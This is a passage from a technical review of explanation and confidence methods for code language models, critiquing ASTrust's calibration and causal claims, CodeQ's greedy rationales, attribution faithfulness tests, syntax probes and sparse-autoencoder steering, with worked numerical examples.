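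Khati and colleagues also report what they call self-reliance, in which a category depends mainly on earlier tokens of the same category. Their table supports this for asserts, whose strongest influence in each prompt type was other asserts, which makes sense because assertions often follow one another in a similar form. The paper also gives loops as an example, but the same table contradicts this. With the first prompt type, punctuation, functional constructs and nouns all influenced loops more than loop tokens did, and several categories also did so with the other three prompt types.

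### Java unit tests

In the Java study, Khati and colleagues used BART-large, which has 400 million parameters, to generate unit tests for 1,000 methods. In the class under test, the method being tested had the highest average influence (0.5), followed by method signatures (0.22) and the class declaration (0.14).

The method under test came first, which is reassuring because a sensible test has to call it and check what it does. The fields of the class had an average influence of only 0.006, yet they had the most selected tokens, about 11,000. As in the Python study, the ranking depends on whether it uses frequency or influence. Someone who looked only at the counts would conclude that BART-large writes tests mainly from the fields, despite their low average influence.

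Tokens in the class tended strongly to influence tokens of the same syntax category in the test. For example, operators in the test often depended on operators in the class. Assertions depended on a wider range of categories, including data types, operators and conditionals. The paper later says that the model used data types and operators for assertions "rather than relying on loops and conditionals", which conflicts with its earlier inclusion of conditionals. Within the generated tests, object-oriented constructs influenced declarations with a probability of 0.9, while all other influences were close to zero.

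The table of influences by location uses the minimum probability rather than the mean or median. Khati and colleagues chose the minimum because the averages showed many categories influencing one another. But a minimum can depend on a single unusual case, and it tends to get smaller as more cases are added, which puts common categories at a disadvantage. The paper uses this table to show that fields influence declarations. The paper does not report whether the generated tests compiled or found bugs, so it is unclear whether the tests that drew most heavily on the method under test were better.

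## Whether confidence in a syntax category tracks correctness

A low ASTrust score on a condition helps a reviewer only if low-scoring conditions are wrong more often than high-scoring ones. A reviewer can read a score of 0.4 as a 40% chance of being correct only if about 40% of the conditions with that score are right. Palacio and colleagues support their assumption of calibration with an earlier study of code models and their own causal analysis.

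### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model has written ten conditions, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.5. Tests show that three of the five at 0.9 are right, and two of the five at 0.5.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into buckets of similar confidence. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bucket and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the bucket:

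ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

For the ten conditions this is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.5|, or 0.2.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the code is right and 0 if it is wrong. Here it is 0.29. The skill score compares this with the Brier score from assigning every prediction the overall success rate, in this case 0.5. That constant forecast scores 0.25, so the model's skill is (0.25 − 0.29) / 0.25 = −0.16. The negative value means that the model's confidence was a worse forecast of correctness than using 0.5 for every condition.

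Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct condition has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gets 0.5.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | Skill score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (the model's own) | 0.20 | 0.29 | −0.16 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (the overall success rate) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
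| 0.6 and 0.4 (corrected afterwards) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

The middle row has a perfect ECE but does not help a reviewer choose which condition to check. The last row shows that a correction can remove the calibration error without changing which conditions rank highest. A reviewer needs a good ranking to decide what to check first, and also needs calibrated confidence to use a fixed threshold such as ASTrust's 0.6.

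### Tokens, lines and whole functions

ASTrust relies on *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* by Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), which tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B. It reports that models of this kind are well calibrated for single tokens, with Codex as the example. A token counts as correct here if it matches the one in the original code. Matching the original token is close to what the models learned to do in training, so good calibration is not surprising.

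The results were much worse for longer pieces of code that had to pass tests. The table gives the ECE, with the skill score in brackets, when the confidence is the average token probability.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | Codex | CodeGen2-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| completing one line (DyPyBench) | 0.46 (−0.87) | 0.50 (−1.07) | 0.50 (−1.16) |
| writing a function (HumanEval) | 0.23 (−0.18) | 0.35 (−0.38) | 0.66 (−2.39) |
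| writing a function (MBPP) | 0.14 (−0.09) | 0.19 (−0.03) | 0.61 (−1.80) |
| repairing one line (Defects4J) | 0.73 (−3.39) | 0.69 (−2.68) | not reported |

Every skill score is negative. Among completed lines with an average token probability above 0.9, only 52% passed the tests.

A model can be well calibrated on tokens but poorly calibrated on lines. If a line has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the average is 0.9, but the probability of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. For line completion, the product of the probabilities was closer to the success rate than the average was, with an ECE of 0.15 or 0.16. The product was poorly calibrated for whole functions. GPT-3.5 solved 65% of the HumanEval problems, but the product had an ECE of 0.63 because it measures the probability of one exact text, and many other texts would also pass.

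ASTrust's node scores are medians or means over several tokens, so they probably share the overconfidence of the average, especially for large constructs such as loops. Spiess and colleagues did not test scores for syntax-tree nodes. Their work supports the assumption in ASTrust's dataset study, which scores existing code token by token, but not the score a reviewer would see on a generated loop or condition.

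Even for single tokens, a model can be calibrated overall without being calibrated within each category. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to 900 punctuation marks and 100 operators. If it gets 747 of the punctuation marks right (83%) and 53 of the operators (53%), it is right 800 times out of 1,000 and looks perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is far too high for the operators, where mistakes are more likely to matter. ASTrust needs calibration in each of its ten categories, and neither study measured that.

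Spiess and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to past outcomes and uses it to correct the confidence. On line completion, this raised the skill of the average token probability to between 0.07 and 0.09. The German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, so the probabilities contain some information about correctness. But when they fitted the correction to the product of the probabilities on line completion and applied it to whole functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A correction for loops might fail in the same way on conditions, and each category would need its own examples with known outcomes.

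The choice of how to summarize token probabilities also matters. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) applies these measures to the minimum and lowest-K token probabilities, which are strict summaries that ASTrust does not offer.

### Newer models and instruction tuning

More recent evidence comes from instruction-tuned models, which are trained further on examples of requests and good responses. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 measures of uncertainty on programs generated by four such models with seven or eight billion parameters: CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenCoder. The measures included token probabilities, entropy, disagreement between samples, and another model's assessments of the programs. For each combination of model and benchmark,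 the measure that best separated failing programs from passing ones had an AUC between 0.598 and 0.696. The lowest of these AUCs is about the same as in the invented example above, and the highest is not much better. No measure was consistently the best.

In one of the paper's examples, the task requires comparing all pairs of elements in a list. CodeLlama wrote one program that does this and another that compares only neighbouring elements, and the two had similar average token confidence. Each token in the faulty program is a plausible continuation of the one before. The mistake is in the algorithm, which can be wrong even when no single token is unlikely.

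Rathnasuriya and Yang found that in failing programs, the model's confidence often stayed high even in the regions where it was lowest. A reviewer who went straight to the lowest-scoring leaf of an ASTrust tree could therefore still miss the fault.

They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder. Tuning could make a model more confident in programs that failed, without consistently making it better at distinguishing failures from successes. A tuned model may therefore have higher confidence scores in every syntax category and still give a reviewer less warning of mistakes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, which might reward a model for code that passes tests. Because such training no longer aims only at predicting human text, the calibration that Spiess and colleagues found for tokens may not hold after it, but this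 would have to be measured separately.

Here too, correcting the confidence afterward brought the probabilities closer to the success rate. But the corrected scores predicted little beyond the benchmark's overall pass rate, as in the middle row of the invented example. All four models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may do better.

### do-code

ASTrust's causal analysis uses do-code, which the same group presented in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023). The method tests whether a property of the code, such as a bug or a comment, changes how well a model predicts or only tends to occur alongside something else that does.

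The usual measure of prediction in this work is cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives high probabilities to the actual tokens. A model might have a higher loss on buggy methods because of the bugs, but also because these methods tend to be longer and loss adds up over more tokens. Length would then be a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome.

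For example, suppose short methods have a loss of 1 and long ones a loss of 2, with or without bugs. There are equal numbers of buggy and fixed methods, but 80% of the buggy ones are long, compared with 20% of the fixed ones. The average loss is 1.8 for buggy code and 1.2 for fixed code, even though the bugs themselves don't affect the loss. Half of all the methods are long, so do-code would give both groups the same half-and-half mix, and both averages would become 1.5.

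The general procedure has four steps:

1. **Model.** Researchers draw a structural causal model, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and an equation for each variable. Here length (Z) has arrows to both bugs (T) and loss (Y), and bugs have an arrow to loss.
2. **Identify.** They work out which confounders to adjust for. Setting T by intervention, written do(T = t), removes every arrow that leads into T, so length no longer affects which methods have bugs.
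3. **Estimate.** They calculate the average treatment effect (ATE), the difference that the intervention makes to the average outcome.
4. **Validate.** They run refutation tests, which change the data or the diagram in ways that should have a known result.

The adjustment in the example follows the formula

P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ_z P(Y | t, z) P(z)

An ordinary comparison would use P(z | t), the mix of lengths within each group, instead of P(z), the mix in the whole dataset.

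In the do-code paper, Palacio and colleagues found a strong association between bugs and loss. The distance between the loss distributions for code with and without bugs was 0.67, where 0 means no difference. After they adjusted for the number of tokens, the average treatment effect was only −0.0002. A model's number of layers also correlated strongly with its predictions, but the estimated effects were close to zero. The method can therefore overturn a conclusion suggested by correlation alone.

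Four refutation tests check the causal estimate. Adding a random variable as a common cause or dropping a random part of the data should leave the estimate unchanged. Simulating an unmeasured confounder should not change it drastically. Replacing the treatment with random values (a placebo) should bring it close to zero.

### The estimated effect of syntax on loss

For ASTrust, Palacio and colleagues took the model's probabilities for 14 node types as the treatments and the loss on each snippet as the outcome. They adjusted for the snippet's number of tokens, the number of nodes and levels in its syntax tree, and its cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code. They ran this analysis on the models with the lowest and highest overall scores. The table shows some of the effects, with correlations in brackets.

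| Node type | GPT-Neo-125M | CodeGen-2B-mono |
|---|---|---|
| `identifier` | −1.78 (−0.56) | −2.89 (−0.80) |
| `)` | −0.85 (−0.37) | −1.49 (−0.54) |
| `string` | −0.36 (−0.31) | −0.55 (−0.43) |
| `if_statement` | −0.21 (−0.22) | −0.11 (−0.11) |
| `for_statement` | −0.10 (−0.16) | −0.01 (−0.07) |
| `if_clause` | 0.19 (−0.01) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| `lambda` | 0.20 (−0.04) | 0.06 (−0.05) |
| average accuracy (baseline) | −1.60 (−0.38) | −1.78 (−0.38) |

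A negative effect means the loss is lower where the model predicts the construct better. Most effects are negative, and identifiers have by far the largest effect. Palacio and colleagues conclude that syntax categories influence a model's quality. They also say the result confirms that token probabilities are well calibrated.

### Why the relation is largely built in

Cross-entropy loss on existing code is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual tokens:

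L = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

The category scores summarise the same probabilities. Take the three tokens `letter == character`, treating each name as one token, and suppose the model becomes better at predicting names:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| probability of `letter` | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| probability of `==` | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| probability of `character` | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| average for identifiers | 0.3 | 0.6 |
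| loss | 0.92 | 0.45 |

The identifier score rises and the loss falls because both are calculated from the numbers in the top three rows. One can predict the direction of the change without running the program or knowing whether `==` was the right operator. If the other tokens' probabilities stay the same, raising any token's probability must lower the loss.

The size of the effect depends partly on how common a construct is. In the example, doubling the probability of both names lowers the loss by 0.46, while doubling only one lowers it by 0.23. Names and closing parentheses occur throughout most Python code, which alone may explain why they have the largest effects in ASTrust's table. The effect of −2.89 for identifiers is therefore poor evidence that learning names matters more than learning loops.

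The small positive effects do not support the causal reading. If the 0.20 for `lambda` were causal, predicting lambdas better would make the model's overall predictions worse, which is impossible if everything else stays the same. More likely, snippets with easily predicted lambdas also contain code that is hard to predict, and the four confounders did not capture this difference. The estimates may also be noisy, because lambdas are rare. Palacio and colleagues say they expected the positive effect because models trained on ordinary text have had no fine-tuning on lambdas. That might explain a low score for lambdas, but not why a higher score would go with a higher loss. The estimate is also positive for CodeGen-2B-mono, which was trained on Python.

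The analysis also cannot confirm calibration. Suppose a programmer wrote `==` and two models both gave it a probability of 0.3. The first model gave the remaining 0.7 to `=`, so its top prediction is wrong. The second spread the 0.7 over many tokens, none above 0.1, so its top prediction is `==`, which is correct, at a probability of only 0.3. Both models have the same operator score and the same loss for this token, 1.20. Calibration depends on this difference in their top predictions, which neither the treatment nor the outcome records.

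The original do-code study had this problem to a lesser degree, because its treatments were changes that someone could make to the code or the model, such as fixing a bug or adding a layer. It listed token probabilities and cross-entropy loss as two possible outcomes, whereas ASTrust treated one as a cause of the other.

### What confounder control and placebo tests can rule out

Palacio and colleagues defend the analysis by citing the confounders they adjusted for and their placebo tests. They do not discuss the overlap between the scores and the loss. They argue that if a model's probabilities were unreliable, the estimated effect would shrink and reveal the problem, but the two models in the `==` example show that the effect need not shrink.

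Adjusting for confounders addresses the concern that identifiers might appear to matter only because snippets with well-predicted names also happen to be short or simple. But even among snippets of similar length and complexity, the loss is still computed partly from the identifier probabilities.

A placebo test replaces the identifier probabilities with random numbers and checks that the effect disappears. Passing it shows only that the estimation method does not find an effect where there is none. Any component of a total would pass. For example, a shop's January takings would show a strong "effect" on its takings for the year, even after adjusting for the shop's size, and random numbers in their place would show none. Yet January's takings are part of the year's total, not a separate cause of it. The ASTrust paper does not report its placebo results, but good results would not answer this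 objection.

### An independent outcome

Measuring calibration by category on the existing dataset would be a fairly easy improvement. For each position, researchers would record the model's most probable token, its probability, and whether it matched the programmer's token, then calculate ECE and a skill score separately for operators, identifiers and so on. They would have to run the models again, because Palacio and colleagues stored only the probability of the programmer's token. This check would still count `char` as an error where the programmer wrote `letter`, even if either name would work. Even for whole lines, about half of the test-passing completions that Spiess and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 did not match the original.

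Test results avoid this problem, but a failed test doesn't show which part of the program is wrong. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) located the faults by repairing the programs. They had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder write programs, ran hidden tests on them, and used stronger models to search for the smallest change that would make each failing program pass. They labeled the tokens changed by the repair as wrong and the rest as right. In one program, the only token labeled wrong was a `>=`.

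These labels come from running the code, so they do not depend on the probabilities under test. Applied to ASTrust, they would show whether conditions that needed repair had lower scores than those that did not, and whether a score of 0.6 indicated the same chance of correctness for a condition as for an operator. The comparison should use leaves or the smallest construct around each change, because otherwise any loop containing a faulty condition would also count as faulty.

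Gros and Devanbu report that probes trained on a small model's internal representations can predict, to some extent, which lines of code will need changes, including lines written by much larger models. The probes reached a skill score of about 0.2. This does not validate ASTrust, which uses no trained probe, but it provides a standard for judging the syntax scores.

The labels also have weaknesses. GPT-4o failed 953 of 1,775 problems, and the researchers had repairs for 546 of them, including 112 that fell back on a reference solution. The other 407 failures were excluded, and they may include the programs with the most serious faults. Model-written repairs replaced an average of 16% of a program's tokens on HumanEval+ and 46% on LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. A repair that replaces nearly half of a program doesn't show which condition or loop was wrong. A missing check is even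 harder to assign to a syntax category, because the faulty program has no token for it that ASTrust could score.

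## Whether attributions reflect what the model uses

Suppose CodeQ explains the `charac` in the counting function by pointing to `character` in the signature. The model may have relied on that word, or it may have written `charac` for some other reason. Calibration and test results can't show which is true, because they concern the output, not what led to it. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the prompt or the model and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

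### Deleting the important tokens or keeping only those

A deletion test removes the tokens that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the probability of the prediction falls, which shows whether those tokens were necessary. A keep-only test removes everything else and checks whether the prediction stays the same, which shows whether they were sufficient. The two tests can give conflicting results. For example, `character` appears in both the counting function's signature and the comment above it. If either occurrence is enough for the prediction, an explanation that names only the signature passes the keep-only test but fails the deletion test.

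*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) reports both tests on code. Its model, FOCAL, predicts whether a test passes or fails, and ranks statements using integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change with a tiny change to a token's vector, and integrated gradients adds up these values along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In 300 cases where FOCAL predicted a failure, deleting the three highest-ranked statements reversed the prediction 52.33% of the time, compared with 6.00% for three random statements. FOCAL's confidence barely fell when only the highest-ranked statements were kept, even when that was a single statement. That statement may have decided the prediction, or FOCAL may predict failure for most fragments. Keeping a random statement instead would distinguish between these explanations.

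The deletion result is good evidence for rankings of whole statements in a yes-or-no task, but not for token-level explanations of a model that writes code.

Both tests can give the model text that nobody would write. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often this happens with news text, using an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, an open model from Google. It counted an edited text as unnatural if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. Replacing tokens with a mask symbol made 86% to 98% of texts unnatural, and erasing tokens made 12% to 60% unnatural. When another language model wrote the replacements, only 4.5% to 6.4% were unnatural. Masking may therefore change a prediction because it makes the text look damaged.

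The choice of edit can even reverse the result of testing an explanation. In *ICE* (2026), a procedure for testing attributions, those for Llama 3.1 on Hindi and Chinese text dropped to worse than chance when retrieved text replaced the removed words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its own method came second in a deletion test with Llama but did slightly worse in an insertion test, which adds words back in order of importance. Small amounts of noise could swap the order of words with similar scores, which can affect any test that depends on that order. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that the choice of criterion is not neutral, since common criteria rank the same two explanations differently.

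### Planted causes and random models

Researchers can also build prompts in which they already know what matters. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) joined human-written and machine-written passages, then checked whether the highest-scoring token lay in a passage of the type that the detector had predicted. Vitale and colleagues applied the same principle when they tested FeatureSHAP with irrelevant sentences.

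The best evidence for greedy rationales is also of this kind. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 Large short passages, each with a clue, an irrelevant sentence and a prompt for the answer. One passage mentions Japan, continues with a remark about a dream, and ends with "I was staying in the capital,". They used only passages where the model predicted the same word with and without the irrelevant sentence, so a good rationale should include "Japan" and leave out the dream.

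They compared greedy search with six ways of ranking tokens by gradients or attention. For each ranking, they added tokens from the top until the model made its original prediction. With every method, nearly all the rationales contained the clue, but the methods differed greatly in what else they included.

| Method | Tokens per rationale | Rationales without any of the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
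| gradient norms | 22.5 | 6% |
| gradients times embeddings | 38.0 | 1% |
| integrated gradients | 28.1 | 0% |
| attention rollout (traced through the layers) | 36.9 | 12% |
| attention in the last layer | 16.7 | 13% |
| attention averaged over all layers | 14.5 | 2% |
| greedy search | 7.1 | 43% |
| greedy search, model not fine-tuned | 13.1 | 30% |

Greedy search is designed to find short rationales, which have fewer chances to include an irrelevant word, so part of its lead comes from length. But length can't explain all of it. Without fine-tuning, greedy rationales were almost as long as those from averaged attention, yet 30% of them included nothing from the irrelevant sentence, compared with 2% for averaged attention. Even in the best case, 57% of greedy rationales included something from a sentence that made no difference to the prediction.

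In a second experiment, Vafa and colleagues joined unrelated pairs, each made up of a German sentence and its English translation. A rationale for a word in one translation should not contain tokens from the other pair. Greedy rationales contained an average of 0.12 stray German tokens, compared with 0.40 for gradient norms, the next best method. However, 9% of greedy rationales had at least one stray German token, compared with 6% for gradient norms. For stray English tokens, greedy rationales did better, with 2% containing at least one, compared with 6% for gradient norms.

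Neither experiment used code, and Khati and colleagues adopted the method without repeating them. The design would transfer easily to code. Researchers could put an unrelated function at the top of a file, keep the cases in which the model's completion stayed the same, and count how often the rationales included tokens from that function. These counts would give a useful comparison between methods, although an unchanged completion would not prove that the model had ignored the extra function, because probabilities can shift without changing the top prediction.

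A randomisation test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers but keeps the same prompt. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't reflect what the model learned. A large change is only weak evidence that the explanation is good, since a poor explanation may also depend on the weights. This test would suit CodeQ's global tables. Researchers could run the greedy search on an untrained copy of codeparrot-small, explaining that copy's own predictions on the same programs. If names and general syntax still dominated the counts, the cause would be the make-up of the code or the search.

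### What "faithful by design" covers

Khati and colleagues call greedy rationales faithful by design, relying on the keep-only test that the search uses as its stopping rule. Vafa and colleagues note that sufficiency is a standard measure of faithfulness but that all their rationales are sufficient by definition, so they tested faithfulness with planted distractors instead.

The guarantee also applies only to the fine-tuned copy of the model. In the experiment with GPT-2, greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens for the fine-tuned model and 13.1 for the original, so at least some of the rationales must differ. The longer rationales may not explain the original model better, because GPT-2 behaves oddly on fragments. Given only the word "the" at any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". Some tokens in a rationale may be there just to prevent such behaviour.

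*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that scores predict the effect of changing the input and that the model was trained on such changes. For masking, the model must have been trained on masked text. CodeQ's copy of the model meets this training condition, but the original that programmers use does not. One way to connect the two would be to test whether deleting the copy's rationale from the full prompt changes the original model's prediction more often than deleting the same number of random tokens. Most of the prompt would remain intact, so the original model would have less unnatural text to process.

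Vafa and colleagues start every rationale with the token just before the target, because a transformer, the type of network behind these models, makes its prediction from that position. Khati and colleagues describe starting the search with an empty rationale, but also say they left the algorithm unchanged. If their software works like the original, every rationale includes the preceding token, whether or not it helped the prediction. In code that token is often a bracket, a dot or an indent, so this rule alone would add many selections to the categories Khati and colleagues call shallow.

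When several sets of tokens are sufficient, the category that gets credit can depend on which set the search finds. If `character` in the comment and `character` in the signature are each enough, the search may credit either a comment or an identifier. A table with many identifiers and few comments could then reflect small differences in probability during the search, even though the comments would also have been sufficient.

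The guarantee supports averaged results even less, because it covers only one set of tokens and one prediction. Researchers can't check an average influence of 0.07 from conditionals by running the model on it, so the category tables need their own test. For example, researchers could hide all conditional keywords in a prompt, separately hide the same number of other tokens at similar distances from the target, and compare the effects. If the table is faithful, hiding a category with a high score should change the predictions more than hiding one with a low score.

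### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights, which govern how much each position draws on earlier ones, are appealing as explanations because the model already computes them. This use is disputed, as in the 2019 papers *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Vafa and colleagues, the literature has found that attention-based explanations are generally not faithful but may be plausible.

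Attention weights may not show which tokens a model used, partly because the network mixes information between positions. After the first layer, the vector at `letter` also contains information from earlier tokens, so a high weight on that position doesn't mean the model used the word `letter`. A weight also doesn't show whether a token made the prediction more or less likely. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared attention with the effects of deleting parts of a prompt in question answering, and found that attention was uninformative about those effects when their direction, up or down, was taken into account.

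Attention is still of some use as a rough guide. In the experiment with planted sentences, averaged attention needed fewer tokens than any gradient method. On another set of passages, its top five tokens matched human choices better than those of greedy search.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) showed that in code models, the apparent match between attention and program structure depends heavily on which attention weights researchers count. Earlier studies counted only weights above 0.3, which excluded more than 99.5% of all weights. The remaining weights matched the syntax tree well, but often because they linked neighbouring tokens, which are almost always related in the tree. With a threshold of 0.05, the best attention heads (the separate sets of weights within a layer) captured 30% to 40% of syntactic relations and about half of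 data-flow relations, which connect a variable to the places its value comes from.

The missing relations were mostly between keywords or symbols and names. In one example, `if` attended to `is` but not to `ignore`, the variable in the condition. This evidence doesn't establish Anand and colleagues' conclusion that the models can't work out which path a program will take. They judged each layer by its single best head, which would miss a relation spread over several heads. Information about `ignore` could also reach `if`'s prediction through another token. They found fewer relations in larger models, which perform better on benchmarks, and attribute that performance partly to memorised code. It is just as possible that larger models store these relations in a form that the measure misses.

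### Agreement and stability

Several attribution methods can name the same tokens and all be wrong, because methods with similar assumptions can make the same mistakes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution methods on features inside a language model, which are directions in its internal vectors that stand for recognisable concepts. They switched features off or amplified them and measured the effect on the output. The methods that agreed most with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, agreed poorly with the measured effects.

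Disagreement between methods is no easier to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlations between methods that people treat as interchangeable were below 0.5. But it also points out that many such methods calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. CodeQ and FeatureSHAP also calculate different quantities. If `character` occurs twice and either occurrence is enough for the prediction, CodeQ selects one of them. Leave-one-out, which Vitale and colleagues used in their FeatureSHAP experiments, would give both a score of zero, and exact Shapley values would split the credit between them. Each result is correct for the quantity being measured. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithfulness test to measure the same quantity as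 the explanation, which for CodeQ is whether the target remains the top prediction.

A stability test checks whether an explanation stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, such as renaming a variable. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that token-level scores often fluctuate under such edits. Its own explanations use clusters of internal vectors, and these changed by about a third on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers renamed identifiers.

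A changed explanation can be faithful, however, if the model's behaviour has changed too. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two code models on hardware designs. Adding redundant parentheses made 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's previously correct results wrong, and 27.0% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's. Renaming identifiers raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy by 9.8 points but made 19.5% of its previously correct results wrong. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025), CodeGemma's success rate in predicting a program's output fell from 30.9% to 8.9% after the researchers unrolled loops by writing out each repetition.

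A fair stability test would therefore use only edits that barely change the model's probabilities. CodeQ's categories would probably look stable under such edits, because a renamed variable is still an identifier. But the categories could also hide a real change, since the model might rely on quite different identifiers after the edit while the table stays the same.

### Reading syntax from hidden states

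All these tests treat the model as a black box. Probing examines its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for the tokens. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado, 2022) tried to reconstruct whole syntax trees from these states.

They first turned each tree into numbers. They used a version of the tree in which each construct has two parts and recorded, for every two neighbouring tokens, the height of the smallest construct that contains both. For `selected = element` followed by `break`, the numbers are 2, 1 and 3. Splitting the code at the largest number separates `break` from the assignment, and the next split separates `selected` from `= element`. Repeating this recovers the shape of the tree, and separate labels give the type of each construct.

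The probe then learned to project the 768-dimensional hidden states into a smaller space, where the distances between neighbouring tokens should rank the boundaries in the right order. It trained on 20,000 programs per language. The F1 score combines the share of predicted constructs that are correct with the share of actual constructs that the probe finds.

For Python, the best result was 0.75, from the fourth of GraphCodeBERT's 12 layers. CodeBERT with random weights in its layers reached only 0.37, so the probe did not reconstruct the trees from the tokens alone. Middle layers worked best in every trained model, and 64 to 128 dimensions were enough. But RoBERTa, trained on English books and Wikipedia, scored 0.68, about as well as two of the models trained on code. A model can therefore score well without having learned programming. The probe learns Python's constructs from labelled examples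 and needs only hidden states that distinguish tokens by their context.

Anand and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion using some of the same models. Their method grouped hidden states into clusters without training a classifier. One task was to predict which of five possible distances separated a keyword and a name in the syntax tree. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy fell from 0.79 for the shortest distance to 0.49 for the longest. They took this to mean that the hidden states hold too little information to distinguish common structures. Random guessing would give 0.2, so the hidden states do hold part of this information. Their main results also come from the last layer, whereas AST-Probe worked best in the middle layers.

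They also argue that simple probes are unsuitable because the models don't store syntax linearly. Their evidence is that the method usually needed more clusters than labels. But for keywords and names, four of the eight models formed exactly five clusters for the five distances, which indicates linear storage by their own criterion.

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses what the probe finds, because the probe is trained only to match the parser's labels, and the model's output plays no part in that training. For example, the hidden state at `letter` may reveal that the token is inside a loop simply because it contains traces of `for` and the indentation. The model may still predict the next token without using this information.

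Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado decoded syntax trees but did not intervene on the model to test whether it uses the dimensions that AST-Probe found. Researchers could remove those dimensions while the model generates code, leave the prompt unchanged, and count the syntax errors. If errors rose much more than after removing the same number of random dimensions, the model must have been using something in that space. The random comparison is needed because any change to a hidden state may disrupt later layers, just as deleting text may disrupt a model.

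### Changing the hidden states

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, combined decoding with intervention. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is meant to represent one concept, because a single unit in the original network often responds to several unrelated ones. They ran Gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, on Python problems from MBPP and looked for features whose activity at the end of the prompt differed between problems the model went on to solve and those it failed.

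Tahimic and Cheng describe one feature as a reliable alarm for wrong code, with an F1 of 0.821. It flagged 98.5% of the failing programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged did fail. But the model failed most problems. If they tested the alarm and a similar detector for correct code on the same programs, the published figures imply a failure rate between 59% and 71%. Flagging every program would then give an F1 between 0.74 and 0.83, so the alarm may be little or no better than that. Its AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, also suggests a weak detector. The F1 rose to 0.986 with more random sampling, which they take as a sign of robustness, but a higher failure rate alone would raise it.

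Tahimic and Cheng tested whether such features affect the output by adding a different feature's direction to the hidden states during generation, a technique called steering. This fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. At the implied failure rate, steering every prompt would lower the share of correct programs. They suggest steering only when the alarm predicts an error, but an alarm that flags nearly everything would prevent little of the damage.

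They then changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write this direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, while the same change for a control feature broke 19.0%. The result shows that the model uses the direction, which a probe could not have shown. It is less clear that the direction represents correctness. The damaged model often wrote only comments or nothing, and the direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment signs, so it may only help the model start writing code in the expected format. To support the label "correctness", an intervention on the direction would have to turn working programs into faulty ones that still looked like programs, and do so more often than interventions on a range of control features.

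The study also reports that steering towards correct code increased attention to the test cases in the prompt by 14.6 percentage points, and concludes that good code depends on attending to test cases. The extra attention may be a side effect of steering, because the study didn't change attention separately. Deleting the test cases from some prompts and the problem description from others would test more directly which part the model needs.

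## Whether the explanations help people and repair tools

An accurate explanation of a model may not help anyone find a bug. For the counting function, a useful explanation would help a programmer find the faulty `=` or `charac` sooner than by reading the code alone, without prompting changes to lines that work. The user studies of ASTrust and CodeQ mostly measured people's opinions of the explanations, which are easier to measure.

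### ASTrust's survey

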